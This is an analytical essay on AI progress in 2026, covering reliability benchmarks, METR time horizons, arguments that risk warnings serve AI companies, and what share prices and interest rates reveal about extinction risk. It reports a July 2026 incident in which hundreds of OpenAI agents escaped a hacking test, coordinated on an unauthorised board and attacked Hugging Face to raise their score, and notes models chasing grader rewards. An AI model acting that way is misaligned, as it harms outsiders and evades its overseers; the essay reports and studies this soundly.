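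One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1. Consistency is therefore separate from ability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Over 24 months in which the models became much more accurate, overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents coped well when tools failed, but many still had trouble when someone reworded a request. Newer models broke noticeably fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. They were also noticeably better at judging how likely they were to be right on average, but not consistently better at telling which particular answers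 were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. They had to discard 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them. All the models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, their results suggest that the gap between capability and reliability persists in much stronger models. The gap does less harm where someone checks the work, as programmers do when they read an assistant's code.

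METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, meaning the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its 80% horizon was only about 4 hours. On METR's curve, these two figures imply a k of about 1, which means the odds of failure rise roughly in proportion to task length. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, so the 10-minute figure is only a rough estimate.

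### Work that a computer can't mark

Companies can most easily train models by trial and error on work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and most tests consist of the same kind of work. METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

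OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal records that between March and October its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on ordinary research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that people often have to correct work that looks finished.

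Naam uses such records to argue that the famous charts mislead. He calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well might be up to 10 times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

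His comparison is a strong reason not to judge how well AI can do a job by its time horizon on a benchmark. However, an agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks at OpenAI also finishes about a third of those that would take a person most of a day, so a task's length is only part of what makes it hard for AI. OpenAI's own figures also roughly doubled in seven months.

It is harder to establish whether this makes research as a whole faster. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October and published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence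 METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

METR is sure that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement while the evidence is secret. METR's estimate is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the research still depends mainly on people using AI as an assistant.

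### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the main findings. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although people had previously assumed there were only one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

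METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI had meant the test to measure a dangerous ability in isolation, but the agents used that ability on an outsider's computers to get a better score. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

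In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Emily Bender (2026) argue that the summer's hacks were security failures, and that talk of "rogue models" blames a product for its maker's negligence. They are right about responsibility, since OpenAI ran the test and should answer for the damage. But poor security explains only how the agents got out of the test and into other systems. It doesn't explain why hundreds of them worked together on something nobody had requested, and it should do little to reassure other companies with imperfect security.

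Big Technology calls the attack a glimpse of how a smarter AI might harm people who stand in the way of its goals. The attack shows only part of how that could happen. The agents had a narrow aim, they were taking a test in which breaking into computers was the task, and the harm stayed inside computer systems. The attack doesn't show that an AI could keep operating while people tried to shut it down, or gain the means to kill or permanently disempower nearly everyone, and it would have to do both to cause extinction. Amodei fears a much worse version within a year and Ng sees a fault that engineers can fix, but both could have expected something like this attack.

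OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report therefore can't show how often agents behave this way, but it does refute the idea that AI agents are too weak to do serious harm without instructions.

### Profits and productivity

Most companies have yet to report any effect of AI on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

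Something similar happens in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone must still decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If those steps don't speed up, programmers spend most of the time they save on coding waiting for them.

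Anthropic has seen the same gap between individual and company-wide speedups. In informal polls, its staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed.

These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new methods spread slowly through the economy, and should worry anyone who paid for AI hoping for a quick return. But they are poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to adopt it.

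### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the few experiments on whether AI helps people do something dangerous. The trial randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

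This result is evidence against the claim that a chatbot can turn anyone into a bioweapons maker, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that an attacker needs practical skill. But only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also tested models from mid-2025, and there appears to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. A trial with beginners also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

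### Who forecast better

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters about AI for several years. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Researchers who worry about AI risk have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. November's result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her range, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

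Another forecast, of how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, failed even faster. This time horizon matters because developers read the written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that it is probably 15–40 minutes already, although the model was close to the limit of what the test can measure.

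Predictions of very fast change have failed too. The original version of *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that it overstated the length of the real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. But it may have underestimated the speed of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR's Anthropic study as putting the acceleration several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

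Many forecasters have underestimated how well AI would score on tests, while some of the best-known forecasts overestimated what those scores would mean for ordinary work. No benchmark measures the chance of extinction, so these errors are little evidence about it either way.

### Which parts of the snake oil claim survive

FrontierMath and METR's tasks don't test whether software can predict who will reoffend or be good at a job, so their results don't affect Narayanan's original criticism of such software.

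The charge of hype is also fair against companies that sell agents as dependable replacements for staff or promise quick profits. An agent that usually succeeds but can't detect its own errors is a useful tool, though someone has to check its work and salespeople can easily oversell it.

The results in mathematics and the break-in at Hugging Face disprove the broader claim that chatbots can't do difficult things because they only produce plausible text. This holds whether or not the models understand anything. The snake oil claim is most clearly wrong as reassurance about hacking. In biology, one small trial of old models gives it some support. In AI research, agents still lack judgement, but their success rates are rising quickly, and nobody has shown that the rise will stop.

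The same flaw can also make an AI product either poor or dangerous. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. That gives customers a reason to ask for a refund. The same flaw was dangerous at Hugging Face, where agents pursuing a test score attacked another company.

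## The argument that warnings serve the companies that issue them

Most listeners can judge a warning about a superintelligence that nobody has built only by judging the people who give it. Amodei and Altman sell AI and need enormous sums from investors, so critics ask whether they would give the same warnings if there were no danger. The break-in at Hugging Face is different because it happened regardless of who stood to gain by talking about it.

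### What the companies might gain

Companies that spend as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors that they are selling something extraordinary. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks talk of extinction does this very well because nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks a warning can help sell shares even when the risk is real, and that Coxon's resignation post did so whether or not Coxon meant it to.

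In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggests how warnings might serve the companies that issue them. Studies since the 1940s have shown that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to sceptical or educated people. A chief executive who admits that his product could go badly wrong may seem more honest about everything else.

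In early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Soon afterwards both suggested slowing the whole industry down. Marcus told reporters that this looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to answer a public backlash against AI, according to Daily Sabah. If he is right, the companies were trying to look responsible to a public that already disliked AI, not to frighten anyone.

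Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash of 2008, called the September appeals self-serving for four reasons, according to Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;*. He argued that chatbots will not become artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so there is nothing to slow down. He also argued that competitors are catching up and a slowdown would favour the companies in front, and that companies need hype when they want to sell shares. Finally, he said that if their progress and share sales are slipping anyway, they can present the delay as a choice. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people similarly suspect the companies of wanting to escape a spending race that none of them can win.

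Burry concludes that humanity has nothing to fear, at least for now. That conclusion depends entirely on his view that chatbots can't really reason. Everything he says about competitors and share sales could also be true of a company selling something very dangerous.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Daily Sabah reports that LeCun has made similar arguments. In September Sacks asked a good question: if OpenAI and Anthropic believe their unreleased models are dangerous, why don't they just stop? According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he told them, "You guys are the frontier," and said they don't need the government's help to agree not to build a superintelligence.

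The companies might also shut out rivals without any new law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that by presenting themselves as the safest bet, the largest AI companies attract the investors, chipmakers and cloud companies that smaller competitors need. In the same report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz pointed out that the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and aren't asking for more oversight from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests AI models, which he used to lead. Stosz now works for Transluce, a research lab that does such evaluations, so he isn't neutral either, but the arrangement he is criticising might bring his employer more work.

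The fullest version of the distraction claim comes from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better method, which is to talk about catastrophes that may never come and so make discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms look small. Official papers on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed in May, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. According to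 Kayser-Bril, she pushed some months later to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

This order of events fits his theory but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT came out between the Commission's 2021 paper and von der Leyen's speech, and gave politicians their own reason to reconsider AI. Kayser-Bril also accuses the industry of duplicity because none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. The charge is fair against Musk, who started an AI company the same year, but Altman and Amodei hadn't signed the March letter.

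Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, put the distraction claim in philosophical terms. They take from Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker who wants mutual understanding must say what is true, mean it, and respect the norms of the situation. If a speaker fails to do any of these, listeners may treat what he says as strategic. They conclude that the extinction argument fails all three conditions. Their case that it is untrue relies heavily on a philosophical argument that intelligence is not a property of the matter in a brain, so a machine built on the same principles need not have it. Even if they are right, people can have good reason to distrust an insincere speaker and still be wrong to ignore the danger he describes.

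Some supporters of this claim have worked at the companies. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, and that talk of existential risk makes such matters a lower priority. People who make this complaint often want more regulation. In SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, sees no basis for saying that an existential risk is close, but he worries about AI's effect on computer security and the lack of rules.

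### Alexander's three replies

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, replied to these charges in October 2026. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried long before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about outside experts consists of a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the examples of a few well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio began warning about AI that year too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million.

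So people can fear AI without being paid by an AI company. But researchers are not a random sample of the people capable of understanding AI, and a field can have many worried researchers mainly because worried people chose to join it. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and those who expect it to end the world are more likely to study how to prevent that.

Some outsiders also have ties to the companies. Akash, writing on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that many newcomers to the field hope to work for one of the big AI companies, and that much of the field's money comes from those companies or from a funder close to them. According to Akash, this makes people reluctant to criticise the companies. That is a reason to be careful with the field's opinion of Anthropic or of Amodei's plan, but a weaker reason to doubt its fear of AI itself.

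People who leave can also profit from speaking out. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says these don't invalidate the warnings. The rewards would have to be large to offset what Kokotajlo risked, or the millions that Coxon probably gave up.

Alexander gives very strong evidence that the executives feared AI before they had any AI products to advertise. Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

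This refutes the charge that they invented the danger to sell AI, but not the charge that they now profit from believing in it. In the same 2015 post, Altman hoped for regulation that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". That June he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". By the end of the year he was running a company that he presumably counted among the good guys.

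Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) why sincerity may not be much comfort. He is disturbed that people sincerely expect AI to be able to destroy the world within a few years and still build it at full speed. Scott Alexander wants to leave room for a strategy in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as the plan of an entrepreneur who simply wants America to win, because the careful companies and the entrepreneur all believe they are the good guys and conclude that they should go faster.

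A person who sincerely believes he must build advanced AI first will raise as much money as he can, hire the best researchers and favour rules that hold others back, and so will a person who only wants to be rich. Alexander's early quotations are therefore good evidence against the crude form of the marketing claim, but very weak evidence against regulatory capture, which sincere people can also practise.

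Big Technology argues that if the warnings are marketing, the plan is dumb and has failed, because they have encouraged politicians to call hearings and demand pauses in building data centres just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer Zvi adds that a company using fear as advertising should want its staff to talk about the dangers. He says current employees instead face pressure to keep quiet, especially at Anthropic, and the most worried ones keep resigning in order to speak.

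Zvi's point is good, although the pressure can't be very heavy everywhere. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). A company might also be happy for its chief executive to discuss extinction in a careful essay but object to an engineer posting about it on X.

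The Associated Press's reporting suggests a less foolish plan than the one that Alexander and Big Technology attack. It describes companies that had not wanted Coxon's post but saw it as a chance to draw attention to their own safety work and look like cautious leaders just before asking the public for money. Kokotajlo, who advised Coxon before he resigned, thinks the executives' talk dissipates the political will that had built up. This also fits Marcus's suspicion. It would be sensible for a company that can't prevent alarm to try to direct it, since the company may still profit from doing so.

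### What the companies did

If one of these motives explained the warnings, it should also affect other things the companies do. The table shows roughly what to expect from each motive and, for comparison, from sincere fear.

| Motive | Share prices | Lobbying | Share listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Investors pay more after a warning | Appeals for caution that cost little | Warnings increase before the sale and fade after it |
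| Regulatory capture | Leading companies gain, smaller rivals lose | Costly duties for every developer, limits on free models | No clear pattern |
| Distraction | No clear pattern | Support for rules on future dangers, resistance to rules on present harms | A prospectus that plays down present harms |
| Sincere fear | No clear pattern | Binding limits that also hold back the company asking for them | Warnings that continue after the sale |

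Prices are of little use in testing whether warnings benefit the companies that issue them. The fall in technology shares during September's sell-off is only weak evidence that they don't, because the shares had other reasons to fall. Around the end of October, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). When financial information can change estimates that much, nobody can isolate the effect of an essay warning about AI risk.

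Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for its IPO. It first hoped for $70 to $78 a share but sold its shares at $83, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, making the company worth about $1.75 trillion, even though the Nasdaq index fell by more than 2% that day.

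Two months of warnings evidently didn't put investors off, but it is harder to tell whether the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and investors would have wanted shares in a company growing that fast regardless of Amodei's views on extinction.

Anthropic also had to describe the dangers to the people buying its shares. *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel, 2026) reports that the company told them that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that its public positions on safety might provoke "political backlash". *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) quotes its warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. These passages are weak evidence of sincerity, because American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and their lawyers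 would rather disclose too many than too few.

Warnings may also increase a company's legal risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Amodei's essays would presumably be very useful to a plaintiff who has to prove that the company knew of the danger. An executive who cared only about marketing would have to weigh that risk against the publicity.

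If the warnings were meant to sell shares, they should fade now that Anthropic has gone public. They had not faded on the day of the IPO. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. It will take a year or more to see whether he keeps this up. The founders hold just over half the votes, so other shareholders can't force Anthropic to break the promise or to keep it.

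By contrast, Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, because it had too much to do on safety and alignment and this would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A company that had stirred up fear to sell shares would normally sell them while the excitement lasted.

A less flattering explanation for OpenAI's decision to delay its listing is its finances. A company that lists has to publish its losses and commitments, and Xataka's *OpenAI ya había presentado los papeles para salir a bolsa* notes that OpenAI expects to use up $665 billion in cash by 2030, the first year it expects a profit. OpenAI could also wait because, although it lost $39 billion in 2025, sovereign wealth funds, technology companies and other private investors have so far been willing to finance it, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed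 its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Anthropic gave much the same warnings but listed anyway, and its accounts looked better. Its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, though its net loss was far larger because of a change in the value of its convertible bonds. The difference in finances explains the two decisions better than any difference in fear. Xataka fairly adds that none of this proves safety was an excuse. Altman had said as early as 2023 that superintelligence might require decisions that the stock market would find strange.

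Burry regards the delay as hype too. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he thinks extraordinary precautions make the technology look extraordinarily powerful. But he also says that companies need hype to go public. If he counts both going public and refusing to as confirmation of his theory, neither is evidence for it.

Lobbying is more informative, and parts of the record are awkward for the companies. In June Anthropic proposed a temporary worldwide halt to frontier development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Its guidelines, revised in February, are the kind a company would write if it wanted to keep selling AI while appearing responsible. They separate what Anthropic will refuse to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone.

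Someone who feared a race would do the same, because if the most careful company stops alone, the others carry on without it. This is also the natural answer to Sacks. Amodei has at least held this view for a long time. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

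Burry's claim that a slowdown protects the leaders also has a gap. He says that Chinese developers, and developers who give their models away, are catching up. An agreement among a few American companies wouldn't bind the Chinese ones, so it would shrink the Americans' lead. Trump opposes a slowdown for that reason, and calls talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. The leaders would gain only if the limits applied to their competitors too. Amodei hopes for an agreement that includes authoritarian states, but few people expect one soon.

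Stosz's observation is harder to answer. Someone who thinks his product might kill everyone should want the strictest auditor available, but the companies propose to choose their own. They reply that they have asked for regulation for years and that Trump won't provide it. That explains why they turn to private auditors, but not why they should be the ones to choose them.

The distraction claim is weak when applied to lost jobs, a harm its supporters often mention. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A company trying to distract people from unemployment would not have its chief executive predict so much of it. The claim is more plausible for surveillance, data centres and military use, which executives bring up less readily.

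### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can yet test a warning about extinction, but critics have also dismissed more modest warnings as marketing, and two of those have since been tested against evidence.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Amodei worked at OpenAI and helped create the model. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, though it set up a profit-making arm the following month and soon took a billion dollars from Microsoft. It released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the complete model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Olson concludes that "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

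She is right about GPT-2. The model wrote too poorly to help a propagandist much, and OpenAI could probably have published it at once without harm. But OpenAI had warned about spam and disinformation, not extinction, and had said openly that it wasn't sure its decision was right.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so they could fix their software first. Olson placed this announcement in the same tradition as GPT-2's, although she found Anthropic's evidence unsettling and admitted it was hard to judge without seeing the model.

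The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, did have access to Mythos and found that it could attack a simulated company network from beginning to end, which no model had done before in the institute's tests. Mythos succeeded in only some attempts, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But the warning was substantially correct, and the institute had no shares to sell. By the end of July, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had got into real organisations' computers.

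Both times, critics made the same accusation and the companies had something to gain. Anyone who dismissed warnings as marketing would have ignored both. An examination of the model distinguished the two. Two cases are too few to say how often such warnings are right, and Amodei's forecast about office jobs may turn out to be wrong, as the GPT-2 warning did. Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses had seen no effect from AI on employment over three years, though Amodei's deadline is still some way off.

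### How much to discount a warning

Suppose a company has 1,000 new models, of which 100 are dangerous, so that before hearing anything a listener should think any one of them has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company is about to sell shares and likes attention. It issues a warning about 80% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. That makes 80 true warnings and 540 false ones, and the chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is

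80 / (80 + 540) ≈ 13%

A second company has the same mixture of models but loses customers whenever it gives a warning. It warns about only 50% of its dangerous models and 10% of its harmless ones, which makes 50 true warnings and 90 false ones. The chance of danger, given a warning, is now

50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%

The reluctant company keeps quiet about half of its dangerous models, but its warnings are much stronger evidence because it seldom gives one without cause. The critics are right that motives matter, since the first company's motive makes its warning much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But that warning should still raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to 13%.

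Several warnings should count for more than one if they are independent. If three companies like the first one each examined the same model separately and all gave a warning, the chance of danger would rise from 13% to about 21%. If two of them only repeated the first company's warning, it would stay at 13%. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei within days of his essay, but their agreement added less than three independent opinions would have, because they had been reading the same news, and Altman and Musk had held similar views for a decade.

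A third company might hide true dangers for fear of lawsuits, and warn about only 30% of its dangerous models but 60% of its harmless ones. A listener who hears this company warn about a model should lower his estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. Such a company could exist. Cigarette companies hid a real danger, and Kayser-Bril suspects AI companies of talking about imaginary dangers for similar reasons.

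To show that AI companies behave like this, one would look for real dangers that they had concealed. Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of its research are slight evidence of concealment, though Anthropic gave competition as the reason. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but it then let outsiders investigate.

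## What a chip company's share price can say about danger

Investors seem to be better witnesses than executives, because they lose money when they are wrong and have no product to promote. Someone who distrusts Amodei's warnings might therefore look at Nvidia's share price instead, and argue that people would not pay so much for the company whose chips AI runs on if AI were about to cause a disaster.

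### What shareholders pay for

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future, either through dividends or by buying back its own shares. Investors value a payment less if they have to wait for it or might not get it. To someone who wants a return of 8% a year, $2 due in a year is worth about $1.85 today. The price of a share is the sum of the expected payments, each reduced in this way.

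That sum does not include harm to other people. If a criminal used Nvidia's chips to run a model that shut down a hospital, the patients' losses would affect the share price only if Nvidia ended up paying for them through lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. Philip Morris was one of the best American shares to own in the second half of the twentieth century, while cigarettes killed millions of people. Its shareholders could know that smoking was deadly and still expect smokers to bear most of the losses.

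Extinction would ruin the shareholders too, so it does belong in the price. If payments grow at a steady rate, the price is roughly

price = dividend / (discount rate + yearly extinction risk − growth)

Suppose a chip company will pay $2 a share next year, investors want 8%, they expect payments to grow by 5% a year, and nobody fears extinction. The price is

2 / (0.08 + 0 − 0.05) ≈ $67

A much more capable AI model then comes out. Investors now expect payments to grow by 6% a year, but they also think AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, or about 10% over ten years. The price becomes

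2 / (0.08 + 0.01 − 0.06) ≈ $67

The price is the same, although investors now see a one in ten chance that everyone will be dead within a decade. An observer can't tell the two cases apart, because the price depends only on the difference between growth and risk. If investors expected the faster growth but ignored the danger, they would pay $100. To notice that a third of that value was missing, the observer would have to know how much growth investors expected, and only the investors know that.

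Smaller risks are even harder to see in a share price. In the original example, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, or about 1% over ten years, would lower the price from $67 to about $64.50. Nvidia's shares moved by more than that on the evening of its November results.

The formula assumes that growth and risk stay constant forever, which isn't true of any company, and that shareholders get nothing after extinction. It also treats payments as continuous. With yearly payments, the second price would be nearer $65. The most doubtful assumption is that investors still want an 8% return when growth and risk change.

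Investors also have little reason to estimate the risk of extinction. Someone who fears that a chip company will go bankrupt can sell its shares and buy bonds. But Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that extinction would give stocks and bonds alike a return of −100%. So selling Nvidia to buy something else gives no protection, and the only sensible response is to save less and spend more now.

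The three economists give other reasons not to judge the future of AI from the shares of Nvidia or Google's parent company. A government might seize a company that built such powerful AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. The company that succeeds might also not be publicly traded. Anthropic's listing has weakened that last reason, but OpenAI is still private.

### Why interest rates are a better gauge

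In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made what is still the best market-based case against the idea that transformative AI will arrive soon. They define transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. Their argument uses the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

People have little reason to save this year if they expect to be far richer or dead next year. They lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

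The same reasoning gives a formula. Someone who lends a dollar now gives up a dollar's worth of spending and receives 1 + r dollars next year, if he is alive to spend them. Economists assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and in the simplest version it matters half as much to someone who spends twice as much. People are then content with the amount they lend when

1 + r = (1 + g) / (βs)

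Here g is the growth in consumption, s is the chance that people survive the year, and β is their patience, which Chow and colleagues set at about 0.99. With 2% growth and certain survival, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth is 30% instead, the rate is 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it is about 14%. Growth and extinction risk can offset each other in a share price, but both raise the interest rate.

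Economists often use a simpler approximation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

The term ρ combines impatience with the risk of death, and σ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. Under the same rule, faster growth throughout the economy could also lower share prices. Each extra point of growth raises companies' payments by about a point but raises the discount rate by σ points, so average share prices fall if σ is above 1. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate from mortgage data that amounts to a σ of 10, while their own estimates average about 0.5. So economists disagree even on whether good news about growth should raise the stock market.

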